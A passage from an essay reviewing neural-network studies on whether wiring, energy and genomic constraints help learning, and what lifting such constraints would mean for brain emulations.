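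A limit on wiring can raise performance if it connects each unit to related inputs. In *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026) trained networks to recognise spoken digits from signals divided by pitch, as they are in the inner ear. Networks performed better when each unit received a band of neighbouring pitches than when it received the same number of inputs chosen at random. This advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the pitches before assigning the bands.

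Networks in which every unit received every pitch had far more connections but recognised fewer new recordings, and the gap between their performance on old and new recordings was wider. A penalty on connection strength recovered part of the lost performance.

The kind of limit also had to match the task. Limiting each unit to a single direction of movement helped with recordings of hand gestures. It did not help with pictures of objects that had all been moved in the same way, because the direction of movement could not distinguish one object from another. For those pictures, it helped to limit each unit to a small patch of the image.

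These experiments are the best support for the objection, because a limit that a brain might have evolved merely to save wiring improved learning. The limit probably helped because the ear lays out similar pitches side by side, so the shortest wiring also brings related signals together. That reason doesn't apply to connecting a smell with a childhood memory. The benefit also shrank as Adorante and colleagues made each unit more capable by giving it more internal memory, and on spoken digits it vanished. Biological neurons are complicated, so they may be closer to the more capable units.

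Short wiring may also explain why neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex respond most to edges at similar angles, an arrangement called a *topographic map*. In 2024 Eshed Margalit and colleagues placed the units of an image-recognition network on a simulated sheet of cortex and penalised differences between neighbouring units' responses. An early layer developed a smooth map of edge angles, and a later one developed patches that responded to faces or to places. Nicholas Blauch and colleagues had produced similar patches in 2022 by penalising connection length. Recognition did not improve in Margalit's networks, and a strong penalty made it worse.

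Once such a network has learned, an engineer could delete the units' positions without changing its outputs, because the software uses only the list of connections. The map saves wire in a brain, but a trained network on a computer gets no further benefit from it.

### Penalties on energy and on change

According to the theory of *predictive coding*, the brain suppresses the input it expects, so that mainly surprises get through. Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, asked whether this could arise simply from saving energy. Their networks had 784 units, one for each pixel of an image, and watched handwritten digits appear in numerical order. Training minimised the average size of

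*a* = *x* + *p*,

where *x* is a unit's input from its pixel and *p* is its input from the other units. The researchers show that this keeps both activity and synaptic transmission low.

The networks learned to inhibit the digit that was due next. About 17 units in each network specialised in prediction, and about 550 signalled surprises. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network could no longer improve its predictions as the sequence went on. Disabling the same number of other units had little effect.

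But *a* is zero when *p* = −*x*, so a network that minimises this quantity has to predict its input. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nothing in the training required separate units for predictions and surprises. The networks were trained only to save energy, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would help or hinder any other task.

It does show that the choice of penalty matters. Networks penalised only for their output kept it low through strong, indiscriminate inhibition. They made no sharp predictions and used more energy overall, because synaptic transmission consumed so much. If brains learn in a similar way, removing the energy constraint on synapses but keeping the one on spikes could produce worse learning than keeping both.

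In *Temporal Smoothness Constraints on Efficient Neurobiological Codes Imply Temporal Specialization*, Vastola and Gershman (2026) consider a different constraint, that changing activity quickly uses energy, particularly in slow neurons. They calculate how a group of neurons can best represent the recent history of a signal under this constraint. The penalty for assigning a feature to a neuron is proportional to λτ², where λ is larger for features that vary faster and τ is the neuron's typical timescale. If one neuron has a timescale of 10 milliseconds and another has a timescale of 30, the penalty for assigning a rapidly varying feature to the slow neuron is nine times as large as for the fast one, so the slow neuron should represent the slow feature.

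When information matters much more than energy, both arrangements convey the same amount of information, and energy use only determines which one is favored. When energy matters more, the two neurons represent the same slow feature and some information is lost. The model includes no task or learning, so it can't be used to test whether dividing the work this way would help an animal.

Branching dendrites also seem to save resources without improving learning. Wu and colleagues built image-recognition networks with branching dendrites and no energy penalty. The branches did not meaningfully improve accuracy, even after the researchers removed 85 per cent of the connections. In older studies, dendrites appeared to increase neurons' capacity to learn, but Wu and colleagues suspect that those gains came from sparse connections, whose effect the older studies had not separated from that of the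 branches.

### Does it help to start small?

Jeffrey Elman argued in 1993 that a limit can be most useful at the beginning of learning. He trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial sentences, where a verb might have to agree with a noun several words earlier. The network failed when he trained it on simple and complicated sentences together from the start. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences, and also when he used every kind of sentence but at first erased the network's memory after every third or fourth word. The short memory kept the network from learning the structure of long sentences until it had learned the basic rules. Elman suggested that young children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

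In 1999, however, Douglas Rohde and David Plaut trained similar networks and found that they learned well from the full mixture, and often better than networks that started small. The advantage of the full mixture grew when the sentences became more realistic, with limits on which nouns could go with which verbs. Rohde and Plaut attributed much of Elman's original failure to starting weights that were too close to zero.

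This evidence therefore gives engineers little reason to worry that improving an emulated infant's memory would impair its ability to learn grammar. The other arguments for a slow childhood don't depend on Elman's result.

### A brain built from a short recipe

Anthony Zador proposed in 2019 that the small size of the genome is a useful constraint. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes. The brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Listing which neuron each synapse connects to would take about 36 bits per synapse, or 450 terabytes, which is 600,000 times the size of the genome. The genome must therefore contain general rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the *genomic bottleneck*, and argues that it favours circuits that work in many situations over those that fit one situation exactly.

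Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 by training a small network to generate the connection strengths of a much larger one. They compressed several kinds of network by factors of hundreds or more, and the regenerated networks performed well before any further training, in some cases almost as well as fully trained ones. The compressed networks also adapted better to new data on complex problems, but not on simple ones.

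A network can benefit greatly from good starting weights even if no genome produced them. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) set a network's starting weights from the correlated activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, and added a distance penalty based on the neurons' real positions. The best version reached 98.5, 88 and 95 per cent accuracy on three simple decision tasks. The starting weights helped most. They helped just as much when the researchers shuffled the neurons' positions, but less when they replaced the measured values with new ones drawn from the same overall distribution.

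Several of the comparison networks stayed near chance on two of the tasks. These tasks are not especially hard, so part of the improvement may reflect a poor starting point for those networks. The weights also came from a mouse with a lifetime of visual experience, so they reflect that experience as well as its genes.

The genomic bottleneck has already shaped the adult brain that an emulation copies, and the software stores every synapse separately anyway. The bottleneck would matter to someone designing a newborn brain who was considering specifying each connection individually.

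### Lifting a constraint before or after learning

The strength of the objection depends greatly on when the constraint is removed. *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019) tested this directly. In a convolutional network, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the image, and units that cover different patches share the same weights. A fully connected network has neither limit. The researchers trained a convolutional network on small photographs, converted it at various stages of training into a fully connected network that produced identical outputs, and then continued training it without the limits.

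| When the limits applied | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | About 72% |
| For all 150 rounds, followed by more training without them | About 72% |
| For about the first 20 rounds | Slightly more than 72% |
| Only in setting the starting weights | About 62% |
| At no stage | 55 to 57% |

Lifting the limits after learning did no harm, and lifting them partway through helped a little. Lifting them before learning lowered performance by at least 10 percentage points. Golatkar and colleagues found the same pattern with their penalty on large weights. Networks that had the penalty for only the first 100 of 200 rounds did as well as those that kept it to the end, while adding it after the first 50 rounds didn't help. Timing mattered less for another aid, training the network on shifted and mirrored copies of its images, so the pattern doesn't hold equally for every kind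 of constraint.

The thermometer example suggests why. Once a network has reached weights of 0.5 and 0.5, it makes no errors on its training data, so the weights stay the same when the penalty is removed. A network trained without the penalty stops at the first pair of weights it reaches that makes no errors, and that pair depends on its starting weights.

More experience can make up for a missing constraint. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) notes that a network with less inductive bias must be larger and needs more data and computation. Adorante and colleagues cite image-recognition networks with weak built-in constraints that perform as well as convolutional networks when they are large enough and have enough data. The operator of an emulated infant could buy more computation, but providing more data would lengthen the infant's childhood.

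### A brain that never stops learning

An adult emulation falls between the two cases. The person acquired their existing knowledge under the old constraints, and the experiments suggest that it could survive without them. But if the emulation later studied a new language, the constraints would be gone before that learning began. Similarly, if someone removed the penalty from the thermometer network and then gave it two new instruments, it would keep its good weights for the old pair but might settle on 3 and −2 for the new one.

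Old knowledge would be less secure than the table implies. In both studies the networks kept training on the same images after the constraint ended, whereas a person keeps meeting new things and stores them partly in the same synapses. The networks that d'Ascoli and colleagues released from their limits also stayed close to their constrained state. Connections the old limits would have ruled out never made up more than 8 per cent of the total, by the researchers' measure, compared with about 97 per cent in a network that had never had the limits. Networks that moved too far from that state performed no better than unconstrained ones. A hundred rounds of training may not show what decades of new learning would do.

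Free electricity would not by itself remove the bias from an emulation's learning. In these experiments, the constraint affects artificial networks only through a term in their training rule, and a brain's rules for strengthening, weakening and pruning synapses may have evolved to save energy in a similar way. A faithful copy would follow those rules whatever the price of electricity. An engineer could therefore let the neurons use more energy but leave the learning rules unchanged, which would keep any benefit those rules bring.

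An engineer who wanted to change the learning rules could teach two copies the same new skill, one under the old rules and one under the new, then test both on examples they had never seen. Practised examples might not reveal a difference, because both copies could get all of them right. To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5 and 7 per cent, the engineer would need about 2,200 unseen examples for each copy.
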